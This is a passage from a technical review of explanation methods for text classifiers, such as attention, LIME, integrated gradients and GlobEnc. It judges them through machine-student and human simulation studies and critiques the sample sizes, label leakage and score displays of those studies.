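Attention regularization trains a student to copy a pattern of attention, so the teacher's attention weights should probably suit it. A BERT-base student also has the same design as the teacher, so it can easily reproduce the teacher's patterns. Attention weights might therefore have come out ahead only because they are a convenient format for training a similar network.

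Pruthi and colleagues reply that attention also did well with multitask learning, even for the BiLSTM student that has no attention layer. This is fair, but the results for that student are closer. Attention beat LIME by 1.0 point with 4,000 reviews and 1.2 with 8,000, compared with 2.0 and 1.6 for BERT-base students also trained with multitask learning. With 4,000 reviews, integrated gradients did better than attention.

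The BiLSTM student also improved with highlights that contained no useful information. With 4,000 reviews, random highlights raised its accuracy by 4.7 points and coded highlights by 6.3, slightly more than LIME's 6.0. Pruthi and colleagues write that the coded highlights do not outperform the control without explanations, but they did for this student. A second task apparently helps a weak student when examples are scarce, whichever words it has to mark. Random highlights are therefore a better baseline here than the control without explanations. Attention beat them by 2.3 points and LIME by 1.3.

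Pruthi and colleagues also trained four more BiLSTM students with attention layers, each with different settings, and taught each one with both attention regularization and multitask learning. Attention beat LIME in all eight comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.3 points with attention regularization but only 0.3 to 0.6 with multitask learning. The multitask students had twice as many reviews (4,000 against 2,000), which left less for highlights to add, so the teaching method may not explain the whole difference. Still, it probably accounts for a good part, but not all, of attention's lead over LIME.

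### Why LIME's highlights taught so little

Pruthi and colleagues ran LIME with only two altered copies of each review per token. A 200-token review therefore had 400 copies instead of the usual 5,000, so LIME's scores must have been rougher than those a typical user would see.

They did carry some information, however. Pruthi and colleagues also scored each method on two measures by deleting words and recording how much the teacher's output changed. Sufficiency is the drop in the output when only the highlighted words remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the highlighted words are removed, so higher is better.

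| Highlights | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Attention | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Random | 0.29 | 0.04 |

LIME ranked first on both measures. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to LIME fitting its linear model to texts with words missing, much like the texts these measures use. They also object that such texts no longer resemble real reviews, so the teacher's outputs on them may be a poor guide to its usual behaviour.

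The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different predictions. LIME was better at finding the words whose removal changes the output on one review, while attention was better at marking words that help a student predict the output on other reviews. Someone who wants to know the effect of removing a particular word has a reason to prefer LIME here, even though it did little to help the student.

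The format of the highlights may also have hurt LIME's results more than attention's. Marking the top 10% of tokens hides the size of every score and, for LIME, the sign as well. Pruthi and colleagues also gave some students the teacher's complete attention weights instead of the top 10%. This raised accuracy by 0.9 points with 500 reviews (p = 0.03) but by only 0.1 with 2,000. They did not run the same test with LIME, so nobody knows how much a student could have learned from its full, signed scores.

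Highlighting more words with LIME did not help. In an experiment with 2,000 reviews and attention regularization, students matched the teacher 93.0% of the time when LIME marked the top 5% of tokens and 92.0% when it marked the top 40%, compared with 92.6% with no highlights. With attention highlights, agreement stayed between 94.6% and 95.3%.

### Thirty crowdworkers

Pruthi and colleagues then ran a similar test with people. They split 30 crowdworkers into three groups, which saw attention, LIME or random highlights. Each person studied 40 reviews with explanations of the teacher's predictions, then guessed its output on 20 new reviews without explanations. As in Hase and Bansal's test, the teacher had misclassified half of the reviews, so a person who always gave the correct sentiment would score 50%.

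| Highlights studied | Predicted the teacher's output (%) |
|---|---|
| LIME | 68.0 |
| Attention | 69.0 |
| Random | 75.0 |

None of the differences was statistically significant (p = 0.87 for LIME against attention, 0.35 for random against LIME, and 0.14 for random against attention). All three groups did much better than 50%, so people were not simply reporting the true sentiment. They may have learned something from the 40 examples, or the teacher may have failed on reviews that people also misread. The study had no group without highlights, so it could not show whether highlights of any kind helped.

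The groups were too small for this result to show that the two methods are equally useful to people. If each group had ten members and the p-value of 0.87 came from an ordinary t-test, the one-point gap between attention and LIME has a standard error of about six points. A 95% confidence interval would then run from LIME being 12 points better to attention being 14 points better. A study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if that difference is at least about 18 points. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 2.6 points, which was attention's lead over LIME with BERT-base students and 1,000 reviews, it would need roughly 400 people in each group.

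Underpowered studies are common in language research, according to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020). They miss many real improvements, and the differences that reach significance tend to be exaggerated. Experimenters can calculate beforehand how many participants they need. For *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021), whose participants judged lists of related words, a power calculation gave a minimum of 15 crowdworkers per topic. That figure doesn't transfer to predicting a classifier, where people vary a great deal, but the same kind of calculation would have shown that ten per group was too few.

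More participants might not have been enough, because the highlights showed neither the sign nor the size of a score. People also have their own ideas about how to judge a film review, and Pruthi and colleagues suspect that such preconceptions make it harder to simulate a model. The researchers suggest letting people check their guesses about the model by querying it with their own inputs.

### Which attention weights the student sees

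*Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up involving some of the same researchers, repeated the machine test on IMDb reviews with a small ELECTRA model, another transformer. It left out LIME but compared several ways of summarizing the teacher's attention. All the students learned by matching their attention to the explanation.

| Explanation | 1,000 reviews (%) | 2,000 reviews (%) |
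|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Attention, last layer | 83.2 | 91.5 |
| Attention, all layers | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| Attention, learned mix of heads | 92.6 | 92.8 |

With 1,000 reviews, the last layer's attention did not help, whereas an average over all layers added 2.3 points. The learned mix was much better than either. Fernandes and colleagues found it by giving each of the teacher's 48 attention heads a weight and adjusting these weights to make the student's predictions more accurate. This used more information about the teacher than the other methods had, so the comparison is uneven. But the result suggests that the usual averages lose much of the information in attention weights that could help the student.

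Integrated gradients helped the students in Pruthi and colleagues' study, but here the student did worse with them than with no explanations. Fernandes and colleagues think this may be because they skipped the step of selecting the top tokens. They instead passed every score through a softmax, which turns a large negative score into a weight near zero. A word that counted strongly against the output would then appear unimportant to the student.

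Fernandes and colleagues also compared the explanations with words that people had marked as reasons for a verdict. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, integrated gradients scored 0.53, attention from all layers 0.68 and the learned mix 0.73. This is evidence that attention highlights look plausible to people, but the people who marked the words never tried to predict the model's output.

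### Attribution maps for translation

Research in 2025 and 2026 extended the idea to machine translation. A translation model produces one token at a time, so its explanation is a map with a score for every pair of source and target tokens. The students receive this map as an extra input, rather than learning to reproduce it, and combine it with their own attention scores both in training and at test time. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* also includes a teacher and student test, for question answering.

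Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025), in *Quantifying the Overlap*, compared maps from attention, saliency and Value Zeroing. Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to each input token. Value Zeroing, a post-hoc method, sets a token's value vector to zero and measures how much other tokens' representations change. The researchers kept only the strongest link in each row of a map, then trained student models from scratch on 200,000 sentence pairs. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

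For French to English, BLEU was 28.8 without a map, 30.0 with saliency, and 40.0 with either attention or Value Zeroing. Attention and Value Zeroing also beat saliency on the other three language pairs, each coming first on some. However, the reference was a human translation, so these scores measured how closely the output matched the right answer rather than how well it predicted the teacher's output.

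The maps also leak the answer, since the teacher computes them for the translation that the student has to produce. A control in the same study shows how much this could help the student. Nourbakhsh and colleagues made maps that linked source and target words with the same part of speech, such as noun to noun. These maps contain nothing about the teacher, yet they raised BLEU for French to English to 43.5, more than attention did.

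*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods and came closer to measuring prediction. In one experiment, the student models had to reproduce the teacher model's own translations. The table shows BLEU against those translations for students that multiplied their attention scores by the attribution map, usually the most effective way to combine the two.

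| Map | German to English | French to English | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 53.4 | 59.5 |
| Attention | 75.4 | 82.9 | 81.6 |
| Value Zeroing | 74.2 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| Gradient × activation, last encoder layer | 70.0 | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 67.3 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 59.7 | 58.7 | 66.7 |

Attention and Value Zeroing were again about equal and ahead of the gradient-based methods. Value Zeroing is a post-hoc method, so the result does not favour attention over post-hoc methods in general. The result also does not cover LIME, which Nourbakhsh and colleagues left out because computing it for so many sentences would have taken too long. The students did not see signed scores. For the gradient-based methods, the experimenters reduced each token's gradients to a length, which cannot be negative, and rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1.

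Leakage remains a problem in this experiment because the students still received a map of the translation they had to predict. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting and use the scores only to rank the methods. They also tried random maps, which made translations of the human-reference data slightly worse than no map did. This shows that not just any map helps, but a useful map could still contain information about the translation and none about how the teacher produced it.

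The ranking also depends on the teacher and on where the student uses the map. The results above come from the teacher Marian-MT, with the maps applied in the encoder, the part of the student that reads the source sentence. With a larger teacher, mBART, attention put most of its weight on the last source token, and Value Zeroing was clearly better. On German to English, scored against human translations, multiplying by the attention map gave a BLEU of 39.0, compared with 51.4 for the Value Zeroing map. When the student applied Marian-MT's maps in the layers that link the translation to the source, attention mostly made the student worse. On French to English, it lowered BLEU by 7.2 points, while integrated gradients raised it by 4.7.

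Nourbakhsh and colleagues offer an explanation that is also relevant to the film-review results. They trained a separate transformer to reproduce each method's maps and found that students gained most from the maps whose top three source tokens it could recover. Across methods, the overlap between the original and reproduced top three tokens correlated with BLEU at 0.88 to 0.97. They conclude that "the student benefits from what it can imitate". If so, attention may work well for machine students partly because they are built like their teachers, an advantage human readers would not have.

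## Reading highlighted text in one colour and in two

People have to interpret highlighted words, whereas machine students can copy a teacher's attention directly. Two studies since 2023 tested how well people use highlights based on attention and on post-hoc scores. Bhan showed attention, LIME and SHAP scores in shades of blue, with every negative score set to zero. Participants classified film texts about as quickly and accurately with attention as with LIME. In *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI*, Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer (2024) kept the negative scores and used green and violet to distinguish them from positive ones. Their participants guessed a classifier's output correctly just as often with an attention-based score as with LIME, although they rated LIME higher.

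The first result fits the idea that LIME did better on the hotel reviews because its scores are signed. The second gives that idea little support, but the study was too small to provide strong evidence for or against it.

### Film texts in shades of blue

All 100 participants in the first study worked at Ekimetrics, a data science consultancy that also employed Bhan and the four co-authors. Fifty of them judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Two groups of 25 judged genre, one telling horror from comedy and the other action from drama. Only the genre groups were told that the colours might help, and only they were asked to balance speed against accuracy.

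Each participant labelled 100 texts. Each text was randomly assigned shading from attention, LIME, SHAP or random numbers, so everyone saw about 25 texts of each kind. In this respect the design is better than Lai and colleagues' design, which compared separate groups of people.

The attention score, which Bhan calls CLS-A, is the one Lai and colleagues used. The classifiers were DistilBERT models, which have six layers instead of BERT's twelve.

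Bhan set negative LIME and SHAP scores to zero to make them more comparable with attention weights. The highlights no longer show which words counted against the model's output, but LIME's still hint at what the output was, because every word in blue counted towards it. Suppose the model labels the invented review "Dull plot, superb acting." as positive. LIME shades "superb" dark blue and "acting" faint blue, and leaves "Dull" blank, while attention shades "Dull" and "superb" almost equally. If the model had labelled the review negative, LIME would probably have shaded "Dull" and left "superb" blank.

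| Experiment | Measure | Attention | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, sentiment | Seconds per text | 10.52 | 10.83 | 10.74 | 11.21 |
| | Correct (%) | 96.1 | 96.4 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| 2, genre | Seconds per text | 9.13 | 8.72 | 8.74 | 8.79 |
| | Correct (%) | 80.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 79.9 |
| 3, genre | Seconds per text | 10.85 | 11.25 | 11.66 | 12.28 |
| | Correct (%) | 85.9 | 84.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 |

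(The paper is inconsistent about which genre task was experiment 2, and its results section doubles the number of participants in each experiment.)

### Where attention differed from LIME

Participants were 0.3 to 0.4 seconds faster with attention than with LIME in experiments 1 and 3, and 0.4 seconds slower in experiment 2. Bhan tested each method only against random highlights, so these differences have no p-values.

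One-tailed t-tests on each participant's average times compared each method with random highlights. In experiment 1, participants were significantly faster than with random highlights only when they used attention (at the 0.1% level). In experiment 3, they were significantly faster with attention again, and also with one post-hoc method. Bhan names this method as SHAP in one sentence and LIME in the next, and the average times make LIME more likely. In experiment 2, no method beat random highlights, and participants were slowest with attention.

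Experiment 1 does not show that attention beat LIME. LIME was 0.38 seconds faster than random, and attention was 0.69 seconds faster than random. Two methods that differ this little can easily fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold.

Bhan also fitted a regression to each participant's times, to account for the length of the text, the classifier's confidence and how many texts the participant had already labelled. In experiments 1 and 3, participants were then significantly faster with each of the three methods than with random highlights, and the evidence was strongest for attention. In experiment 2, there was again no significant improvement with any method. The table gives the average coefficients, in rescaled units rather than seconds. A more negative number means a faster response compared with random highlights.

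| Experiment | Attention | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0061 | −0.0034 | −0.0048 |
| 2 | −0.0027 | −0.0100 | −0.0094 |
| 3 | −0.0107 | −0.0104 | −0.0032 |

After this adjustment, attention and LIME have nearly equal coefficients in experiment 3. The coefficient is larger for LIME in experiment 2 and for attention in experiment 1, so neither method is consistently faster.

The significance tests cover reaction time but not accuracy. Experiment 1 produced about 1,250 answers per method and the other two about 625 each. Assuming the answers are independent, a difference in accuracy between two methods is unlikely to be due to chance if it is at least about 1.6 points in experiment 1, or four or more in the others. Attention and LIME differed by 0.3, 1.8 and 1.0 points across the three experiments, and neither beat random highlights by enough in any of them. The only large enough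 gaps were in experiment 3, where SHAP was 5.9 points behind attention and 4.9 behind LIME.

In the abstract of the published version, Bhan goes further and writes that attention is significantly better than random on both reaction time and accuracy. According to a summary of the study on the Ekimetrics website, all three methods did better than random on both measures. But LIME was less accurate than random in experiment 2, SHAP was less accurate in experiment 3, and attention was slower in experiment 2.

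Even the gains in speed are hard to interpret, because nobody in the study saw texts without highlights. Random highlights may slow readers down by drawing their eyes to irrelevant words. Attention and LIME could then look helpful only because they distract people less. Accuracy on the sentiment task also had almost no room to improve, since participants got 95.2% right with random highlights.

### Correct answers and the model's output

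Bhan used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the accuracies in the table are also the rates at which participants agreed with the model. These rates don't measure how well participants could predict the model, because they could match it every time just by labelling the texts correctly.

Bhan also concludes that explanations are better when the classifier is more confident. In a model of participants' accuracy, attention tended to help most, compared with random highlights, on texts where the classifier's probability was high. But a text that is easy for the classifier is often easy for people too, and no one varied confidence separately from difficulty. Bhan also writes that higher confidence went with faster answers in all three experiments, but the average coefficients in the appendix have the matching sign only in experiment 1.

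### How GlobEnc scores a word

Böck and colleagues used GlobEnc rather than raw attention weights. GlobEnc, a method from Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), combines the weights with other parts of the network.

A token with a short value vector contributes little to the weighted sum, even if its attention weight is large. GlobEnc therefore measures the length of the vector after the network multiplies it by the weight. It also includes the residual connections, which add a token's previous vector to its new one in each layer, and the normalisation steps that rescale the results. Modarressi and colleagues leave out the direct effect of the feed-forward network, another part of each layer, because they cannot split its output among the tokens in the same way.

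This gives one table of scores per layer. GlobEnc traces the final CLS vector back to the words by multiplying the tables of successive layers, a technique called rollout. Suppose 0.6 of CLS's content in one layer comes from the position of "acting", and 0.5 of that position's content came from "superb" in the layer before. "Superb" then gets a score of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 through this route, and GlobEnc adds up the scores from all such routes.

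The additions greatly change the ranking of words. Modarressi and colleagues compared several scores with gradient saliency, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Task | GlobEnc | Raw attention with rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.77 | −0.11 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.78 | −0.06 |
| Hate speech | 0.72 | 0.12 |

Saliency is itself only an estimate of what mattered, so agreement with it doesn't prove that GlobEnc is faithful. But the agreement does mean that GlobEnc highlights would usually look quite different from the raw attention highlights in Bhan's study, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

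Like attention weights, GlobEnc's scores have no sign, because they are built from lengths, which cannot be negative.

### Guessing a classifier's output in green and violet

Böck and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to separate counter speech, which opposes hateful messages, from other YouTube comments. It classified 72.7% of the test comments correctly. The study first appeared in Böck's diploma thesis, *Comparing Explainability Concepts for Transformer-based Language Models* (2023), which reports 14 participants. All of them were familiar with explainable AI.

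The participants first read five comments without colours and guessed the classifier's output for each. They then saw the same five comments with highlights from LIME, integrated gradients and GlobEnc, without knowing which method had produced which highlights, and guessed again each time. They also rated their confidence in each guess from 1 to 5. Nobody told them the classifier's actual output. All three methods used the same colours, green for positive scores and violet for negative ones, with stronger colours for larger scores.

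| Display | Correct guesses out of 70 | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 27 | 38.6 | 3.6 |
| LIME | 36 | 51.4 | 3.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 38 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| GlobEnc | 36 | 51.4 | 3.5 |

Böck and colleagues conclude that explanations "strongly assist the users in predicting the model's output". Participants' accuracy was at least 12.9 points higher with highlights, but still only about 50%, the level expected from random guessing. Their below-chance accuracy without highlights needs explaining. Some told Böck afterwards that the comments lacked context and that they could not tell what the writers had meant. If first impressions of these comments were misleading, anything that made people doubt those impressions would have moved accuracy towards 50%, even if it contained no information about the classifier. Participants were indeed less confident with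 LIME and integrated gradients than with plain text, though hardly less so with GlobEnc.

Repetition could have had the same effect, because the plain text always came first and every guess with an explanation was at least a second attempt at the same comment. Repetition also makes the methods harder to compare, because a participant who had settled on an answer with LIME's colours could repeat it with GlobEnc's.

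With so few comments, one of them could also account for the whole gain. Each comment accounts for 14 of the 70 guesses in a row of the table, so if nine people switched from a wrong guess to a right one on a single comment, that alone would raise accuracy by 12.9 points. The comparison between methods is no more precise. Even if all the guesses were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy between LIME and GlobEnc would run from 17 points in LIME's favour to 17 in GlobEnc's.

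Label leakage may also have contributed to the gain, since participants saw the colours while guessing. But these colours revealed less about the class than the red and green in the hotel-review experiments, where each colour stood for one class. According to Böck, green marked words that counted towards the predicted class, so a mostly green comment could be counter speech or not. Participants had to work out the class from the meaning of the green words, which is easy with "superb" but harder with words from a YouTube argument.

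The colours fit GlobEnc poorly. Böck rescaled the scores to a range from −1 to 1 before colouring them. GlobEnc's original scores cannot be negative, so either its highlights contained no violet or the rescaling turned its lowest scores violet. In the second case, violet would have marked words as counting against the output when they had merely mattered little.

As in Bhan's study, the experimenters used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. This time they asked participants about the model, but anyone who answered with the true labels would still have scored 100%.

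### Higher ratings for LIME

In a second task, the same participants rated explanations of five other comments on a scale of 1 to 5. They could see the true and predicted labels while rating. The averages come from Böck.

| Criterion | LIME | Integrated gradients | GlobEnc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.43 | 3.00 | 2.79 |
| Sufficient | 3.07 | 2.76 | 2.24 |
| Increases trust | 2.89 | 2.54 | 2.24 |
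| Satisfying | 2.79 | 2.47 | 2.00 |
| Helpful | 3.26 | 2.79 | 2.19 |

LIME's lead over GlobEnc was significant on every criterion (p < 0.001). Its lead over integrated gradients was narrowly significant on every criterion except satisfaction, with p-values from 0.028 to 0.049.

These ratings don't reliably show how well the scores explain the classifier, because participants now saw each method in its original display instead of the shared green and violet one, and could have been rating LIME's layout. Böck also suspects that some participants found LIME easier because they had used it before. In the guessing task, which used the same display for all methods and hid their names, participants made the same number of correct guesses with LIME and GlobEnc. They made two more with integrated gradients, but were least confident with that method.

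In the thesis, Böck treats the ratings as tendencies rather than definite findings and recommends neither integrated gradients nor GlobEnc for this kind of classifier.

### Removing the highest-scoring words

Böck and colleagues also checked the scores without human readers. They removed the four highest-scoring tokens from each text, one at a time, and recorded the change in the probability of the predicted class. They did this for 535 of the YouTube comments and for 55 replies from HateCounter, a smaller Twitter dataset for which they had trained a second BERT classifier.

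If the scores are right, removing these tokens should lower the probability, and removing higher-scoring tokens should lower it more. The median change was close to zero for all three methods on both datasets. Removing LIME's tokens caused the clearest drops, mostly on the Twitter replies. With integrated gradients and GlobEnc, removing a supposedly important token sometimes raised the probability.

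On the Twitter replies, the median correlation between a token's score and the change in probability was −0.54 for LIME, −0.39 for GlobEnc and −0.16 for integrated gradients, where −1 would be ideal. On the YouTube comments, the correlations for GlobEnc and integrated gradients were spread over the whole range from −1 to 1, and LIME's were strongly negative for many comments but far from all. Each correlation was calculated from only a few tokens, so some of the spread is noise.

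LIME has an advantage in this test because it computes its scores by removing words. Pruthi and colleagues made the same argument about their similar measures. Böck and colleagues add that a comment with several swear words may keep its class when one is removed, so a small change doesn't always mean the score was wrong.

LIME therefore led on word removal and ratings but not on guessing. Integrated gradients came last in the correlations on the Twitter replies and first in the guessing task, though its lead there was too small to mean anything. The word-removal test and the guessing task measure different things, and the guessing task used only YouTube comments, where the evidence for any of the scores was weaker.

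### What the missing sign could explain

In Bhan's experiments, LIME's highlights were blue, like attention's, and left out negative scores. The lead LIME had on the hotel reviews disappeared, as expected if showing the sign of the scores had produced it. This agrees with what Lai and colleagues found when they removed the sign from their SVM's highlights.

However, LIME also had less chance to show an advantage on the film texts, because people can tell whether a review praises a film more easily than they can spot a fake hotel review. Bhan did not test a signed version of LIME, and it too might have added nothing to 96% accuracy.

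In the green and violet display, LIME did no better than GlobEnc, and integrated gradients did better by two guesses out of 70, although both give signed scores and GlobEnc does not. This is weak evidence that the sign is not enough to help people predict a model, because the study was small and GlobEnc may pick better words than raw attention does. The sign was also less informative here than on the hotel reviews, because green did not stand for a fixed class.

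Comparing the two studies cannot settle whether the sign has an effect. They used different classifiers, texts and attention scores. Participants were asked for the true label in one study and for the model's output in the other. Those in one study saw each text once, and those in the other saw each text four times. Any of these differences could hide an effect of the sign or create the appearance of one.

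Neither study showed the same LIME scores both with and without their sign, and nor did the hotel-review study. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) does change only one property of its explanations, but that property is correctness rather than sign. Its participants used heatmaps to learn to predict how a simulated AI classified time series, such as sensor readings. The heatmaps overlapped the region that determined the class by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and each participant saw only one level. Participants saw the AI's classification after each guess during training but not during the test.

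## Whether LIME helps people more than no explanation

For text classifiers, whether LIME helps people more than no explanation depends largely on whether they can see its scores while predicting the model's output. People who can see the highlights can often work out the output from them. Experiments that removed the explanations before the test found no clear benefit from LIME on text. People learned more from a list of word weights that applied to every text.

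### Film reviews and income records

Hase and Bansal had the same people predict a classifier's outputs before and after they saw explanations. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

One classifier labelled single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The text classifier was a BiLSTM and the income classifier was a small network with two hidden layers of 50 units, so neither was a transformer. The income classifier was right about 83.5% of the time.

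LIME's explanations appeared as numbers in a spreadsheet. For a sentence that began "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys", participants saw five words with signed weights, from +0.15 for "look" to −0.18 for "cynical". Below these, the spreadsheet listed the baseline (0.54), the sum of the weights (−0.13), and the total (0.41). A total below 0.5 indicated "negative", which was the classifier's output. In the counterfactual test, participants had to predict the output if "cynical and serious" became "crass and deliberate". The spreadsheet gave them the sign and size of each score, which the highlights in most other studies leave out.

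Hase and Bansal compared LIME with four other explanation methods. Anchor gives a short rule, such as the presence of one word, under which the output will very probably stay the same. Decision Boundary edits the input step by step until the output flips. Prototype is a separate classifier that shows the known example most similar to the input. Composite combines LIME with the other three.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Before seeing the explanations, participants correctly predicted 62.7% of the outputs on text and 70.7% on the income records.

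| Explanation | Text | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (−8.6 to 10.6) | +11.3 (2.4 to 20.1) | +5.7 (−3.4 to 14.8) | +5.3 (−5.3 to 15.8) |
| Anchor | +1.7 (−7.7 to 11.1) | +5.0 (−3.6 to 13.6) | +0.9 (−9.6 to 11.3) | +5.7 (−2.3 to 13.6) |
| Prototype | +3.7 (−6.0 to 13.4) | +1.7 (−8.4 to 11.8) | −2.6 (−12.2 to 7.0) | +9.5 (1.0 to 18.1) |
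| Decision Boundary | −1.9 (−15.2 to 11.3) | +5.3 (−4.8 to 15.4) | −0.9 (−12.8 to 11.0) | +2.5 (−9.1 to 14.1) |
| Composite | +3.8 (−7.3 to 14.9) | +0.3 (−10.0 to 10.6) | −2.1 (−10.6 to 6.4) | +7.4 (−2.0 to 16.7) |

The study's figures for text and for income records each combine both kinds of test, and its figures for each test combine both kinds of data. So it gives no separate estimate for forward simulation on text.

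LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points on the income records (p = 0.014) but by only 1.0 point on text (p = 0.83). These results do not establish that LIME works for tables but fails for text. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them runs from about −3 to 23 points. The interval for text alone also includes gains of up to ten points.

The gain on the income records is uncertain too. Only two of the 20 intervals in the table exclude zero, and about one would do so by chance if no explanation had any effect. The result for each combination of explanation and data comes from about four tests. Participants also predicted the same items in both rounds, and no group repeated the task without explanations, so practice could have caused some of the improvement.

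Participants rated LIME highest on both text (4.8 out of 7) and income records (5.4). Prototype was rated lowest on income records, at 4.2, although it was the only explanation with a clear gain in counterfactual simulation. In the counterfactual test, ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. On income records, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points, and the range for text was similar.

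### Guessing with the highlights in view

An earlier experiment produced much larger effects, but it kept the highlights on the screen. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, asked crowdworkers to guess the output of a simple feedforward network. In one task the network labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and in the other it assigned newsgroup posts to a group on Christianity or one on atheism.

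Each text had 10 or 20 highlighted words, either chosen at random or ranked as most important to the output by LIME, saliency or omission. Omission deletes one word at a time and records the change in probability. Nguyen ran LIME with both 500 and 5,000 altered copies of each text, and collected 15,300 guesses in the main experiment.

| Highlighted words | Film reviews, correct guesses (%) | Newsgroup posts, correct guesses (%) |
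|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.2 | 61.6 |
| LIME, 500 copies | 79.8 | 74.0 |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 85.1 | 76.1 |
| Omission | 86.8 | 74.4 |
| Saliency | 85.1 | 79.0 |

Nguyen did not include a group that saw plain text, and random highlights are a poor substitute. On negative reviews that the network had classified correctly, people with ten random highlights correctly guessed the output only 48.4% of the time. They could have got these right by recognising that the review was negative, so many of them apparently judged by the highlighted words instead of reading the text. LIME's 33-point lead over random words on film reviews is therefore probably larger than its lead over plain text would have been.

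A better reference point is the score of a reader who always identifies the true class. Because Nguyen chose many texts that the network had misclassified, this reader would have matched the network on 61.7% of the film guesses and 69.4% of the newsgroup guesses. People with LIME highlights from 5,000 copies beat both figures. With ten LIME words, they also guessed correctly 74.8% of the time on positive reviews that the network had labelled negative, compared with 35.5% for ten random words.

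Much of this success probably comes from label leakage, because every highlighted word counted towards the output. Nguyen never tested whether people could predict the network's output on another review without highlights.

People guessed less accurately when the highlights were worse. In a further test on film reviews, Nguyen replaced some of the ten saliency words with random ones. The share of correct guesses fell from 86% with no replacements to 80% with two, 76% with four and 65% with eight. LIME also did about five points worse on film reviews with 500 copies than with 5,000, so the small number of copies that Pruthi and colleagues used may have weakened its results in their study too.

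Highlights worked badly when the network's associations differed from the readers'. The network had learned to treat "quentin" and "clint" as signs of a positive review. When omission highlighted ten words, including these names, to explain a wrong "positive" output, most people guessed that the output was "negative".

### Editing hotel reviews to change BERT's output

Hotel reviews are a harder test because people have few reliable intuitions about which words suggest a fake. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues used the same Chicago reviews as Lai and colleagues, but asked people about the classifier's output instead of whether the reviews were fake. The study divided 173 crowdworkers into seven groups of about 25. Two groups worked with a logistic regression, a linear classifier that was 87.8% accurate, and five with a BERT classifier that was 89.8% accurate.

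During training, participants guessed the classifier's output for a review and then saw the actual output, the classifier's confidence and, in most groups, highlights. They then had up to three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence or change its output. The output, confidence and highlights updated as they typed. Participants could reword the review, for example by replacing "My husband and I" with "We", as long as they didn't change the guest's experience, such as by making a pleasant stay unpleasant.

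Participants got a test review after every two training reviews, and they guessed and edited without highlights on the test reviews. This strained memory less than Hase and Bansal's design, in which participants saw all the explained examples before the test. Each person worked through 20 training and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes and, by editing, saw BERT's or the linear classifier's output on about 225 different texts.

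One BERT group saw no highlights, one saw highlights from LIME and one saw highlights from integrated gradients. For the other two, Arora and colleagues trained a linear student, a simple model that learned to imitate BERT's outputs on 13,700 additional hotel reviews. One of these groups saw words highlighted according to the student's weights. The other also saw the 20 words with the strongest weights for "genuine" and the 20 for "fake".

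| Explanation during training | Correct guesses of BERT's output (%) | Test reviews flipped (%) | Fall in BERT's confidence on test reviews (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 12.4 | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6 | 13.6 | 10.4 |
| Linear student's weights | 60.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| Linear student's weights and word list | 55.7 | 31.6 | 23.6 |

(The guesses include training reviews, since participants always guessed before any highlights appeared.)

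None of the explanations made people significantly better at guessing BERT's output. Adjusted for which reviews each participant saw, the difference between LIME and no explanation was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −5.5 to 5.4). This estimate is more precise than Hase and Bansal's and rules out a gain as large as the one they found for LIME on income records. Even seeing the exact weights of the logistic regression did not help people guess that model's output (54.5% correct, against 53.1% without them).

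LIME did not help with editing either. People who had trained with it flipped fewer test reviews than those who had trained without explanations, although the difference could be due to chance. LIME also did not help during training, when participants could see its highlights, which is surprising because its scores are supposed to estimate the effect of removing words. Participants flipped 14.4% of reviews with LIME and 15.0% without explanations, compared with 23.6% with integrated gradients.

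The participants used the highlights. With LIME, 67% of their first substitutions fell on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, compared with about 20% expected by chance. That share was higher than with any other explanation, but editing the words LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than editing those highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear student.

The group with the word list lowered BERT's confidence on test reviews by 14.3 points more than the group with no explanation, after adjustment (interval 8.7 to 19.9), and flipped 18.7 points more of the reviews (10.8 to 26.6). The evidence is weaker for the linear student's highlights without the list, which lowered confidence by 5.0 points more than no explanation, with an interval that includes zero (−0.7 to 10.7).

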